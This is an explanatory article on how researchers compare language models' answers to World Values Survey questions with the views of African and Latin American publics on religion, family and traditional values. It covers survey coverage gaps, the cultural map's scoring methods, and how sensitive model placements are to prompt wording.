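# How language models differ from African and Latin American publics on religion, family and traditional values

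## The surveys, the cultural map and where African and Latin American publics stand

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them to predict text, using a very large body of writing, much of it English, and then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. If a user asks how important God is, or whether abortion can be justified, a model will usually pick an answer. Since about 2022, researchers have measured how close such answers are to what most people in a given country would say by putting questions from international opinion surveys to models and comparing the replies with those of national samples.

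Much of this work has found that models answer rather like people in northern Europe and the English-speaking countries when the prompt names no country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) found this for five OpenAI models, with the largest gaps for African and Middle Eastern countries. African and Latin American publics are an obvious test case, since many of them report strong religious belief and national pride. But the survey data need as much care as the model answers, because these publics differ a great deal among themselves and much of Africa has no recent figures on some of the questions that matter most.

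### The surveys

The World Values Survey (WVS) is a network of research teams that has interviewed national samples about their values since 1981. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports that the survey has reached over 450,000 people in 120 countries. The questionnaire has about 250 questions. Each national team has to raise its own money, according to *World Values Survey*, a page by the Institute for Futures Studies, the survey's contact in Sweden. This probably explains some of the gaps in its African coverage.

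Fieldwork comes in rounds called waves. Wave 7, the latest complete one, ran from 2017 to 2023. Wave 8 began in January 2024 and is planned to end in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*, so there will soon be newer figures than those below.

The European Values Study is an older sister project that asks many of the same questions in Europe. Researchers who want both usually use one of two merged files, which are easy to confuse. The Integrated Values Surveys (IVS) combine all waves of the two projects. Tao and colleagues used the part from 2005 to 2022, which holds 393,536 interviews from 112 countries and territories. GESIS, the German archive that curates the European data, publishes the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which covers only the latest round and holds 156,658 interviews from 92 countries and territories. Ghana, for example, is in the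 IVS but not in the joint file.

### Ten questions, two axes

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten questions to condense the WVS into a map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the horizontal axis from survival to self-expression values. The table follows the sorting in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* and uses the codes from the data files.

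| Question | Code | Answers | Answer that moves a country up or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional–secular axis** | | | |
| How important is God in your life? | F063 | 1 (not at all) to 10 (very) | Low |
| Can abortion be justified? | F120 | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | High |
| How proud are you of your nationality? | G006 | 1 (very) to 4 (not at all) | Not proud |
| Would greater respect for authority be a good thing? | E018 | Good, don't mind, bad | Bad |
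| Which qualities should children learn at home? | Y003 | Index from −2 to 2 | Independence and determination, not faith and obedience |
| **Survival–self-expression axis** | | | |
| Can homosexuality be justified? | F118 | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | High |
| Can most people be trusted? | A165 | Yes, or need to be very careful | Yes |
| Have you signed a petition? | E025 | Have done, might do, would never | Have done |
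| How happy are you? | A008 | 1 (very) to 4 (not at all) | Very happy |
| Which national goals matter most? | Y002 | Index from 1 to 3 | Free speech and more say for the people |

Two of the ten are indices built from longer questions. For Y003, the interviewer shows a list of ten or eleven qualities, such as independence or good manners, and the respondent picks up to five. Only four of the listed qualities count toward the index. For Y002, the respondent picks the two most important of four goals: maintaining order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Respondents count as more "post-materialist" if they pick more say in government or free speech, and most so if they pick both. The scales also run in different directions. A 10 on the question about God is the most traditional answer, while a 10 on abortion is the least traditional, and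 a researcher who forgets to reverse one of them will put countries in the wrong half of the map.

Abortion and homosexuality sit on different axes of the cultural map, although everyday speech counts both as "traditional values" and a churchgoer in Lagos or Bogotá would hardly separate them. A country that becomes more accepting of homosexuality moves right on the map, not up. A study that places a model close to Nigeria on the traditional–secular axis therefore doesn't show whether the two are close on homosexuality. Comparing traditional values in the ordinary sense requires both axes or, better, the answers to the separate questions.

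The separate questions are also safer to use because very different answers can add up to the same coordinate. *Cultures as networks of cultural traits* (2020), a re-analysis of the WVS questions, gives Mexico the happiest average of any country, 1.387 on a scale where 1 means very happy. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) weights the parts of each axis equally and uses a pooled happiness average of 1.89. On that scaling, Mexico's happiness score moves it as far toward self-expression as 2.2 extra points on the ten-point homosexuality question would. A Latin American country can therefore sit well to the right of an African one partly because its people say they are happier.

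To draw the map, Tao and colleagues followed the WVS's own recipe. They standardised each person's ten answers and ran a principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted sums of answers along which people differ most. They then rescaled each person's two scores:

- survival–self-expression = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38
- traditional–secular = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position on the map is the average of its people's scores. The map is meant for comparing countries, and its two axes account for over 70% of the variance between national averages. They account for 39% of the variation among individuals, so the map does not show most of the differences between one Nigerian and another.

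Zero marks a position near the average respondent's, not a neutral one. In Daryani and colleagues' pooled data, the average respondent rates the importance of God at 7.67 out of 10, but rates how justifiable abortion and homosexuality are at 3.23 and 3.58. Daryani and colleagues also use different units from Tao and colleagues, so distances in the two studies can't be compared directly. The average country lies 0.40 from the centre of Daryani and colleagues' map, while distances between countries on Tao and colleagues' map reach 4 or more.

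The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) announcement says the vertical axis shows how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the horizontal axis shows how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. It adds that societies move from lower left to upper right as they grow richer and better educated, and calls this an "emancipatory moral progression". That phrase is a moral judgement about the direction of the axes, and a comparison can report that a model lands above and to the right of Ghana without treating the model's values as better than Ghanaians'.

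The historical claim is also open to dispute. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved apart worldwide while growing more alike within regions. Rich Western countries and the rest of the world diverged most sharply on tolerance and self-expression. If the finding is right, a model whose answers track Western opinion will be further from most African publics today than a similar model would have been in 1990.

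### Where the two clusters lie

The latest published map dates from February 2023 and shows 111 societies. It uses the 2017–2022 survey round where it can. For some countries without recent interviews, it uses earlier waves, according to *New World Values Survey* (2023), a press release from Welzel's university, Leuphana University Lüneburg. Nearly all the African and Latin American countries on the map fall into two of its eight groups, "African-Islamic" and "Latin America".

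The African-Islamic cluster, which includes Nigeria, Ghana, Zimbabwe and Ethiopia, fills the lower left of the map, where traditional and survival values are both strong. The Latin American cluster is also in the traditional half but further right, from around the middle of the survival–self-expression axis to somewhat past it. Uruguay is at the cluster's more secular and self-expressive edge, and Colombia is among its most traditional members.

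The WVS draws the published map by hand, so positions on it are approximate, as the Institute for Futures Studies warns. A comparison should instead use coordinates from the spreadsheet that the WVS released with the map, or coordinates computed from the interviews.

One of the models Tao and colleagues tested was 0.20 units from Finland on the cultural map, about 1.57 from Uruguay and 3.95 from Ghana. Ghana must therefore be between 3.75 and 4.15 units from Finland, and Uruguay only about 1.4 to 1.8. Uruguay is closer to Finland than to Ghana.

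The Institute for Futures Studies uses WVS answers to score countries from 0 to 100 on personal freedom, tolerance and equality. This index is not one of the map's axes, but it gives a fuller view of the spread between countries. It covers all ten countries below, though Ghana's score comes from older interviews. The dates and languages are from the GESIS file.

| Country | Latest interviews, 2017–2022 round | Languages | Freedom, tolerance and equality (0–100) |
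|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | Jan–Mar 2022 | Spanish | 62 |
| Argentina | Jul 2017 | Spanish | 56 |
| Chile | Jan–Feb 2018 | Spanish | 54 |
| Brazil | May–Jun 2018 | Portuguese | 52 |
| Mexico | Jan–May 2018 | Spanish | 48 |
| Colombia | Nov–Dec 2018 | Spanish | 46 |
| Zimbabwe | Feb–Mar 2020 | English, Shona, Ndebele | 36 |
| Ethiopia | Feb–Mar 2020 | Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya | 35 |
| Ghana | None | – | 33 |
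| Nigeria | Dec 2017–Jan 2018 | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba | 32 |

Uruguay scores the same as the United States, and Argentina the same as Italy. Colombia is sixteen points from Uruguay but ten from Zimbabwe, so the phrase "Latin American values" is imprecise. The four African countries look much more alike, partly because the table leaves out Kenya, which scores 41, and South Africa, which scores 48, the same as Mexico.

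The cluster names are also misleading because the groups follow values and history more than geography. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that the Philippines belongs to the Latin American zone. The African-Islamic zone is a more serious problem for anyone studying Africa, because it groups mostly Christian Ghana, Zimbabwe and Ethiopia with Jordan, Pakistan, Turkey and other Muslim-majority countries in North Africa and Asia. The two sets have overlapping scores on the Institute's index (Jordan 30, Pakistan 31, Nigeria 32, Ghana 33, Zimbabwe 36, Turkey 37), which partly justifies grouping them. But similar totals can come from different answers, and a model could know a lot about Islam in the Middle East and very little about Pentecostal churches in Accra.

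This becomes a problem when a study reports results by cluster. *EthosGPT* (Zhang, 2025) asked GPT-4 to answer as an average person from each of 126 societies and published one error figure per region on each axis. The African-Islamic figure averages sub-Saharan countries with the rest of the zone, so a good average could hide a poor result for Nigeria, or the reverse. Sub-Saharan countries are heavily outnumbered in the 2017–2022 round, so a claim about "African-Islamic" alignment is mostly about the Middle East, North Africa and parts of Asia unless the study lists its countries.

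### Who has answered, and which questions are missing

The joint 2017–2022 file covers only four sub-Saharan countries: Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Kenya (May–June 2021). It leaves out South Africa and all of French-speaking West and Central Africa. The North African countries in the file are Egypt (2018), Tunisia (2019), Morocco (2021) and Libya (2021–22). Latin America is much better covered, with thirteen countries and territories. These are the six in the table plus Bolivia (2017), Ecuador, Peru and Puerto Rico (2018), Guatemala and Nicaragua (both 2019–20) and Venezuela (2021).

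Even fewer countries have enough surveys to track change over time. Daryani and colleagues selected countries with at least three WVS surveys since about 1999, including one in Wave 7, which left 40. Nigeria (2000, 2012, 2018) and Zimbabwe (2001, 2012, 2020) are the only sub-Saharan countries among them. Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Peru have four surveys each, and Brazil, Colombia and Uruguay have three.

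Argentina's interviews took place in July 2017, more than three years before the country legalised abortion, so a model that accurately describes Argentina today could score badly against that survey. Researchers can also unintentionally make the human figures older by averaging survey rounds. Tao and colleagues averaged each country's results over all its surveys since 2005, so their figures for Uruguay combine 2006, 2011 and 2022, while the official map uses the latest round.

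The way people gave their answers may also matter. Interviewers worked face to face in every African and Latin American country in the dataset, whereas the United States sample answered online or by telephone. People tend to give an interviewer in their home the socially respectable answer, and in Nigeria it is fairly clear which answers about God or homosexuality are respectable. This could account for some of the measured gap between countries. Language also complicates the comparison, because the Nigerian interviews were in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, while most model studies ask in English. In Peru, Bolivia and Guatemala the interviews were only in Spanish, which leaves out anyone who speaks just Quechua, Aymara or a Mayan language.

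Sampling error is a smaller worry. Wave 7 surveyed 1,237 people in Nigeria, 1,215 in Zimbabwe and 1,000 each in Chile and Uruguay. With samples of that size, the average on a ten-point question is accurate to within about 0.2 points either way, or a bit more because interviewers work in clusters of neighbouring homes. Sampling error alone could explain any smaller difference between a model and a country.

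Missing questions do more damage, because they are not missing at random. Daryani and colleagues found the gaps concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions, in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. For three of the countries that concern us here they had to drop some of the very questions that define the subject:

- Egypt: God, abortion and homosexuality
- Peru: abortion, homosexuality and national pride
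- Morocco: homosexuality

They kept a question only if more than half of a country's respondents had answered it in every one of that country's waves. A question on this list may therefore still have usable answers in a particular year, so the data file is worth checking before ruling the question out.

The questions that remain for Egypt's "traditional" score cover national pride, respect for authority and the four child qualities. They measure something real, but not what a reader would expect from the label. Daryani and colleagues kept the comparison fair by dropping the same questions from the models' answers for Egypt. Tao and colleagues instead left out Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, because their data had no valid answers to at least one of the ten questions for each country. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, required complete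 data on all ten questions and kept 88 countries, compared with Tao and colleagues' 107. The difference is mostly due to gaps in the data for Europe. Two studies that compare models with the cultural map may therefore use different lists of countries.

Egypt is nevertheless on the official map, and the Leuphana press release cites Egypt, Morocco and Qatar as examples of traditional, survival-minded societies. Egypt's point must rest on fewer than ten questions or on interviews from before 2005, so judging a model's religious views by its distance from that point would be unwise.

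### Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and Pew

Other surveys can fill some of these holes, though none of them asks the map's ten questions as a set.

Afrobarometer, a network of African research institutes, has run national surveys since 1999 and now covers more than thirty countries. Its main contribution is repeated surveys in Ghana, South Africa, Senegal and many other places where the WVS has old data or none. Most of its questions concern democracy, government services and the economy, but it also asks whether people would mind having homosexual neighbours or neighbours of another religion, and it has asked whether citizens should respect authority or question their leaders. Latinobarómetro, based in Chile, has surveyed around eighteen Latin American countries in most years since 1995. It is also mainly about politics, but its surveys are frequent enough for researchers to see whether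 opinion in Brazil or Chile has shifted since the last WVS wave.

Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro are large enough to break down by age, sex, religion or education. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict the spread of human answers in twenty datasets. The two surveys are among the five datasets with enough respondents to support separate targets for groups such as people aged 30 to 49. This makes it possible to test whether a model can predict how young Ghanaians differ from old ones, a difference that a single point on a map cannot show. SimBench used the official English version of every question, so its results do not show how models do in Twi or Spanish.

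The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, covers religion in the most depth. Its large surveys, which are getting old, covered 19 sub-Saharan countries in 2008–09 and 18 Latin American countries plus Puerto Rico in 2013–14, with questions on prayer, belief, religious law and the morality of abortion and homosexuality. Pew has often asked whether society should accept homosexuality, yes or no, while the WVS asks for a number from 1 to 10. If 20% of people in a country say yes to Pew, the country's average on the ten-point scale is not obvious, so a comparison has to put the Pew question to the model without using the cultural map.

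## Placing a model on the map

Researchers place a model on the cultural map by calculating its position from its answers to ten questions. Some record the model's default answers, some ask it to answer as a person from the country, and some ask it to estimate how the country's people would answer. Each method produces a point on the same map, so it is easy to compare points from studies that used different methods and draw a conclusion that neither study supports.

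### What to ask the model

A default answer is what a model gives when the prompt names no country or culture. Such prompts usually still specify whose answer to give. Tao and colleagues told OpenAI's models to answer as "an average human being". In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) distinguished between a prompt that assigned no role beyond the stock instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and one that asked for the answer of a typical human. Daryani and colleagues asked about "a population of adults" without saying where they lived.

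These wordings call for different answers. A model that took "average human being" literally would answer about 8 on God and 3 on abortion, like the average survey respondent, and would land near the middle of the map if its other answers were as accurate. A model that lands beside Finland has either estimated the average wrongly or given the answers its training favours despite the phrase. The ten questions can't distinguish between these explanations. The position is still worth knowing because people who ask a chatbot about abortion usually don't say which country's views they want. But a default answer has no correct value, so its distance from Ghana describes the model and is not an error.

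A persona answer is the answer a model gives when the prompt tells it to be a particular person, such as an average person born and living in Ghana or a 45-year-old Catholic teacher from Medellín. It can be right or wrong about that person, but one person's answer is not a national average. Suppose 45% of a country's people say that most people can be trusted. The typical person there says you need to be very careful, and a model that plays this person accurately will say the same. Under the scoring below, that correct answer alone puts the model 0.20 units to the left of the country's true position, half the distance from the average country to the centre of the map.

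A persona description can also contain the answers being tested. Abels and colleagues built some of their personas by turning real respondents' replies to the map's questions into short descriptions. Placing such a persona on the map would mostly test whether the model can find the answers in its prompt. They tested the method on other WVS questions instead, including ones on divorce, confidence in the police and the importance of religion.

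For a population estimate, the prompt describes a group of people and asks what share of them would choose each option. Daryani and colleagues multiplied each option by its share and added up the results. In an invented example, if a model predicts that 70% of Nigerians would answer 1 on homosexuality, 20% would answer 3 and 10% would answer 8, its estimate of the average is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.1. They asked each question ten times and used the mean. The right answer is the survey result, which has the same form as the estimate.

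A model's default answer can differ widely from its estimate of a public's average answer. For example, it might rate abortion at 8 by default and put the Nigerian average at 2. The 8 reflects the model's own leaning and the 2 reflects what it has learned about Nigeria, so their average, 5, measures neither. Pooling studies creates the same problem when some recorded default answers and others recorded estimates. For that reason, one study may find models far from Ghana and another may find them close, and both may be right. The wording of the prompt, which is often in an appendix, is therefore the first thing to check in any published comparison.

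### From ten answers to a point

Several later studies have copied or adapted Tao and colleagues' procedure, which they published in the journal *PNAS Nexus*. To repeat it:

1. Compute the map's axes from the human answers, as described earlier. Tao and colleagues weighted respondents so that each sample matched its country's population. They also applied a varimax rotation, which turns the two axes until each question counts mainly toward one of them. Keep the means, the standard deviations and the loadings, which are the weights of each question on each axis.
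2. Put the ten questions to the model one at a time. The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, describes the respondent. The message itself holds the question, the answer options and a request to give only the answer. Set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so that the model nearly always gives its likeliest reply.
3. Repeat everything with ten descriptions of the respondent. Nine of them combine "average", "typical" or no adjective with "human being", "person" or "individual". The tenth is "a world citizen".
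4. Convert the replies to survey codes. The model answers the trust and petition questions with letters and the two index questions with lists, and all of these have to become numbers.
5. Standardise the model's numbers with the human means and standard deviations.
6. Apply the human loadings to get PC1 and PC2, then rescale both with the same formulas as for people.
7. Average the ten resulting points and measure the straight line from that average to each country, √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

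The means and loadings come from the survey respondents' answers, so the axes stay fixed however many models a study adds. If a researcher instead standardised the models' answers against one another, the average model would sit at the centre by construction, and any lean shared by all the models would disappear from the map.

Tao and colleagues saw no systematic effect from the wording of the ten descriptions. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the descriptions are close synonyms, and "typical person" and "average individual" were unlikely to produce very different answers. Nguyen and Ahmad ran a harder test by repeating the procedure with ten wordings for each of several tones.

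One question, "How proud are you to be your nationality?", doesn't work for a model answering as an average human being, because such a model has no nationality. It still has to pick a number, and that number shifts its position on the map. Daryani and colleagues dropped the question whenever their prompt named no country, which seems the better choice.

Tao and colleagues also departed from the survey's wording in smaller ways. The survey introduces homosexuality as an action and asks whether it can always be justified, never be justified or something in between. Tao and colleagues asked how justifiable the model thinks homosexuality is. This change probably wouldn't move a model from Finland's position on the map to Ghana's, but a researcher who wants to compare answers with survey averages to within half a point should copy the survey's wording exactly.

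### Where the older OpenAI models landed

Tao and colleagues tested five models. The newest, GPT-4o, dates from May 2024, so the results are out of date, but they are still the figures people quote most often when they call language models culturally Western. The table gives the nearest and furthest countries for four of the models when the prompt named no country.

| Model | Nearest | Furthest | Average distance, all countries |
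|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden 0.24, Norway 0.58, Denmark 0.74 | Jordan 5.14, Libya 5.04, Ghana 4.99 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia 0.86, Iceland 0.97, New Zealand 0.98 | Jordan 4.19, Moldova 4.17, Tunisia 4.11 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands 0.21, Switzerland 0.28, Iceland 0.31 | Jordan 4.34, Libya 4.22, Tunisia 4.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland 0.20, Andorra 0.21, Netherlands 0.45 | Jordan 4.10, Libya 4.00, Ghana 3.95 | 2.42 |

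The fifth model, GPT-3, was 2.39 from the average country, but that figure comes from a single wording because OpenAI withdrew the model before the researchers could try the others.

Ghana is the only sub-Saharan country in the table, and it appears there because it is an extreme case. Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Ethiopia must all have been less than 3.95 from GPT-4o, or one of them would have been listed instead. The only Latin American distance in the article is Uruguay's, about 1.57 from GPT-4o, and Uruguay is not typical of its region. The distances for all the other countries are in the article's supplementary Dataset S5, and without them Ghana's distance can't be generalized to Africa.

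Each distance is easier to interpret when compared with the model's average distance. Ghana was 1.6 times as far from GPT-4o as the average country was, and Uruguay 0.65 times as far, so Uruguayans were closer to this model's default answers than most of the world was. Between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, Ghana went from 1.5 to 1.6 times the average distance, even though its absolute distance fell by about one unit. The average distance fell by nearly as much, because GPT-3.5-turbo was next to Sweden, in a far corner of the map.

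The distance between a model and a country also doesn't show which axis separates them. All five models leaned clearly toward self-expression, but Tao and colleagues found that they differed on the traditional–secular axis. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average, while GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular. GPT-4 was nevertheless 4.11 units from Tunisia. Even if Tunisia were two units more traditional than GPT-4, the two would have to be about 3.6 units apart on the self-expression axis. Most of the gap must therefore have come from questions about homosexuality, trust, petitions, happiness and national goals, rather than those about God, abortion and obedience. GPT-4 may well have been less religious than Tunisians, but the distance alone doesn't show that.

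Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo was 0.21 units from the Netherlands and GPT-4o was 0.45 from it, so the two models were at most 0.66 apart. That is a small difference compared with the four units between either model and Jordan. Describing GPT-4-turbo as one of the more traditional models, as the paper does, suggests a larger contrast with GPT-4o than these distances allow.

Tao and colleagues suggest four possible causes: the English prompts, the training text, the values of a US-based development team, and the human ratings developers use to adjust models. They could only speculate, because OpenAI has published little about how it trained these models.

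### One position worked by hand

Daryani and colleagues use a scoring method that can be done by hand and makes each answer's contribution easier to see than principal component analysis does. For each question, they subtract the survey mean from the answer and divide by the standard deviation, then reverse the sign if a high number is the traditional or survival-minded answer. The position on each axis is the unweighted average of its scores. The vertical axis has eight scores, because each of the four child qualities counts separately, and the horizontal axis has five.

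An invented model rates the importance of God at 3 and the justifiability of abortion at 8, and answers that it doesn't mind whether people come to respect authority more. Its score for God is (3 − 7.67) / 3.06 = −1.53, which becomes +1.53 because a low answer is the secular one. For the rest of the axis, the model answers that it is "quite proud" of its nationality, and its five qualities for children include independence and determination but not religious faith or obedience. Each quality scores 1 if picked and 0 if not.

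| Part of the axis | Answer | Survey mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | 3 | 7.67 | 3.06 | +1.53 |
| Abortion | 8 | 3.23 | 2.81 | +1.70 |
| Respect for authority | 2 (don't mind) | 1.55 | 0.731 | +0.62 |
| National pride | 2 (quite proud) | 1.55 | 0.735 | +0.61 |
| Independence | 1 (picked) | 0.497 | 0.500 | +1.01 |
| Determination | 1 (picked) | 0.365 | 0.482 | +1.32 |
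| Religious faith | 0 (not picked) | 0.410 | 0.492 | +0.83 |
| Obedience | 0 (not picked) | 0.379 | 0.485 | +0.78 |

The model's average is +1.05, which is more secular than any surveyed country in Daryani and colleagues' data, where scores range from −0.65 to +0.83. Still, none of its answers is strange, and many people in Montevideo would fill in the form the same way. It rated the importance of God at 3 rather than 1, and its answer on national pride was fairly patriotic.

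The model lands so far out because it is one respondent, while the map shows averages. A country's people could have the same average answers as the model on God, abortion, authority and pride, but they would disagree about which qualities matter, as any real population does. If 60% picked independence, 45% determination, 20% religious faith and 25% obedience, the country would still be rather secular. Those four parts would score +0.21, +0.18, +0.43 and +0.27, and the country's position would be +0.69, inside the normal range. The model is 0.36 units further out only because a single respondent either picks a quality or doesn't.

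The trust question shows most clearly how much one answer can move a model on the map. The survey codes "most people can be trusted" as 1 and "need to be very careful" as 2, with a mean of 1.72 and a standard deviation of 0.447. A model that always gives the same answer can only score +1.61 for trust or −0.63 for caution. A country can score anything in between, and would reach +1.61 only if every respondent said that most people can be trusted. Since trust is one of five parts of the horizontal score, changing this answer moves the model 0.45 units along that axis, which is further than the average country is from the centre of the map. A model's apparent closeness to Colombia or Zimbabwe could therefore depend on which of the two answers it gave.

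Tao and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because it also standardises scores using individual people's answers and then compares the model with national averages. Averaging over ten wordings helps only if the model's answer changes between them. Fixed answers can still fall within the range of countries, as GPT-4o's do next to Finland, because a high score on one question can cancel a low one on another.

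*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) places OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B on the map without a persona, then plots simulated individuals on the same map, with a rectangle marking the area that real countries cover. Individuals, whether simulated or real, spread over a wider area than national averages do.

There are two reasonable ways around the problem. Abels and colleagues averaged the permitted answers, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. A model that gives a 70% probability to trust (coded 1) and 30% to distrust (coded 2) would then score 1.3 instead of 1. But companies don't always reveal these probabilities. The other way is to compare the model's single answer with individual people's answers instead of averages, for example by reporting the share of Ghanaians who rated abortion at 8 or higher. That share is easy to understand and doesn't require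 a map.

The worked example also shows why the two studies' map units can't be compared. Daryani and colleagues count every part of an axis equally, while Tao and colleagues weight the questions by how answers correlate and then stretch the two axes by different amounts. As a result, no single factor converts one study's units into the other's. Nguyen and Ahmad rescale exactly as Tao and colleagues do, but their units still differ because they standardise country averages rather than individual answers. Country averages vary less than individual answers, so the standard deviation is smaller and the same answer from a model gets a more extreme score. If the standard deviation for abortion were 1.5 between countries, for example, an answer of 8 would score about +3.2 instead of +1.70.

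Ratios of distances are safer to compare across studies than raw distances, and rankings are safer still. If a study reports the model's distance from Nigeria as a multiple of the distance between Nigeria and Uruguay on the same map, readers can roughly compare that ratio with one from another study, although the questions still carry different weights.

### Placements from 2026

When the prompt names no country, newer models still land in or near the Western part of the map, though not always where GPT-4o did. Abels and colleagues found that answers given as a "typical person" fall in the Catholic European zone, which includes France, Spain and Italy. They tested twelve models from five families, but their map plots only one, Google's Gemma-4-31B. The models Tao and colleagues tested were closest to Protestant Europe and the English-speaking countries. The developer, the wording and the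 way of recording answers all changed between the two studies, and any of these could account for the difference, so it doesn't show that models are slowly drifting toward the rest of the world.

Abels and colleagues chose nine of their ten countries, including Ghana, Colombia and Puerto Rico, because they lie on the outer edge of the map. A country at the edge is far from most of the map, so even a model that described the average human perfectly would be some distance from Ghana. The useful measure is how much further from Ghana the model is than the centre of the map.

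Daryani and colleagues asked four models about "a population of adults" and compared the answers with the surveyed positions of 40 countries. The average distance from a country was 0.49 units for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.53 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 0.55 for GPT-5.5 and 0.62 for Qwen3.6-Plus. The centre of the map is on average 0.40 units from a country, so all four models would have come closer to the countries overall by giving the average answer to every question. Their estimates for an unspecified population are therefore off-centre, but only moderately, with average distances that exceed the centre's by 0.09 units for Claude and 0.22 for Qwen. Because these are population estimates rather than the models' default answers, and they leave out national pride, comparing them with GPT-4o's position can't show whether models have become more or less Western.

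When no country is named, the models' answers are close to those they give for some Latin American countries. Daryani and colleagues measured how far naming a country moved each model's answer, and listed the five countries that moved it least. Uruguay and Argentina are on all four models' lists. Naming Uruguay moved Gemini's answer by 0.05 units, and naming Argentina moved Claude's and GPT-5.5's by 0.07. The United States and Chile are each on three lists, and no African country is on any.

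The models describe people in general in nearly the same way as they describe people in Uruguay or Argentina. This compares the models' answers with each other and not with the survey, so it doesn't show that their answers for "a population of adults" match those of real Uruguayans. A researcher who finds a model accurate on Uruguay should therefore check what it answers with no country in the prompt. If the two answers are nearly identical, the accuracy may come from a default answer that happens to fit Uruguay rather than from information about the country. Nigeria is a better test because accurate answers for it are far from the model's default.

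Different models have similar positions on the map. Rajesh (2026), in *Prompt and Prejudice*, a Princeton senior thesis, compared eight models with eight countries and found that the models' default positions covered a much narrower region. This agrees with the older distances, which put GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo at most 0.66 apart on a map that spans more than four units. The choice of country will therefore usually affect the measured gap to African publics more than the choice of model.

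All of these studies use survey questions, which people rarely put to a chatbot in that form. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) instead infers a model's positions from its responses to described situations. It records the probability of an answer in each scenario and rescales it to the range of the matching survey question. On a ten-point question, a probability of 0 becomes 1, 0.5 becomes 5.5, and 1 becomes 10.

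The approach gets closer to how people use chatbots, but the conversion would make a model that was perfectly undecided in every scenario look secular and liberal, and place it far from Nigeria. This is because the world's average answer is not in the middle of these scales. On Daryani and colleagues' survey means, the midpoint of 5.5 scores +0.71 toward the secular side on God, +0.81 toward it on abortion, and +0.60 toward self-expression on homosexuality. The same problem affects ordinary survey questions if a model picks 5 or 6 because it has learned to avoid taking sides.

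## Checking that the position is not produced by the question

A model's position on the map comes from ten short answers, and any of them may change if the researcher rephrases the prompt, reverses the scale or asks again. The model's distance from Nigeria or Brazil is hard to interpret without knowing how far such changes move the model. The human positions also need checking, because political scientists disagree about whether the survey questions measure the same thing in Accra as in Copenhagen.

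### Thirty wordings and ten repeats

Nguyen and Ahmad ran this check on twelve models. The three commercial ones were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other nine were small models that anyone can download, including AceGPT, which had further training on Arabic text, and four from Chinese developers. The prompts used Tao and colleagues' ten descriptions of the respondent, each in three tones. The standard tone only tells the model that it is, say, an average person answering a survey question. The friendly tone also invites it to share its honest thoughts, and the combative tone tells it to answer directly and decisively. Nguyen and Ahmad also sent one of the standard prompts ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance.

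For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(spread over repeats + spread over wordings) / spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. When asked about the importance of God, Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, gave answers with a spread of 1.62 points when the prompt stayed the same and 1.52 points across the thirty wordings. The models' average answers to this question had a spread of 1.90. The ratio is (1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90 = 1.65, so the noise in Gemma's answers is larger than the usual difference between models. Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was much more consistent on homosexuality, with a ratio of (0.48 + 0.49) / 2.16 = 0.45.

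Of the 117 model–question pairs with enough answers to calculate a ratio, 49 were above 1 and 14 were above 2. Adding the two spreads makes these ratios somewhat too high, because independent sources of noise partly cancel out. The usual formula takes the square root of the sum of the squared spreads, which gives Gemma a ratio of 1.17 on God. Using it throughout would bring about ten of the 49 pairs below 1, leaving roughly a third of all pairs above 1.

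The ratio shows whether a researcher can tell one model from another, so a model can fail Nguyen and Ahmad's test and still be clearly less religious than a country's people. Researchers comparing models with publics should instead divide the noise by the gap between the model and the country. If Gemma's average answer on God were 5 and a country's were 9.5, the gap would be 4.5 points and the combined noise 3.14, giving a ratio of 0.70.

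The questions differ a great deal in how steady the answers are:

| Question | Median ratio | Share of models above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities for children | 0.00 | 25% |
| Respect for authority | 0.42 | 33% |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 | 27% |
| Signing a petition | 0.81 | 50% |
| Happiness | 0.87 | 33% |
| Importance of God | 0.95 | 42% |
| Trust | 0.96 | 42% |
| National pride | 1.05 | 64% |
| National goals | 1.18 | 50% |
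| Abortion | 1.38 | 55% |

Abortion is the least steady question and sits on the same axis as the two steadiest, so a single vertical coordinate combines reliable and unreliable measurements. A model close to a public on authority may not be close to it on abortion. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that agreement with a culture on a few issues does not reliably predict agreement on others.

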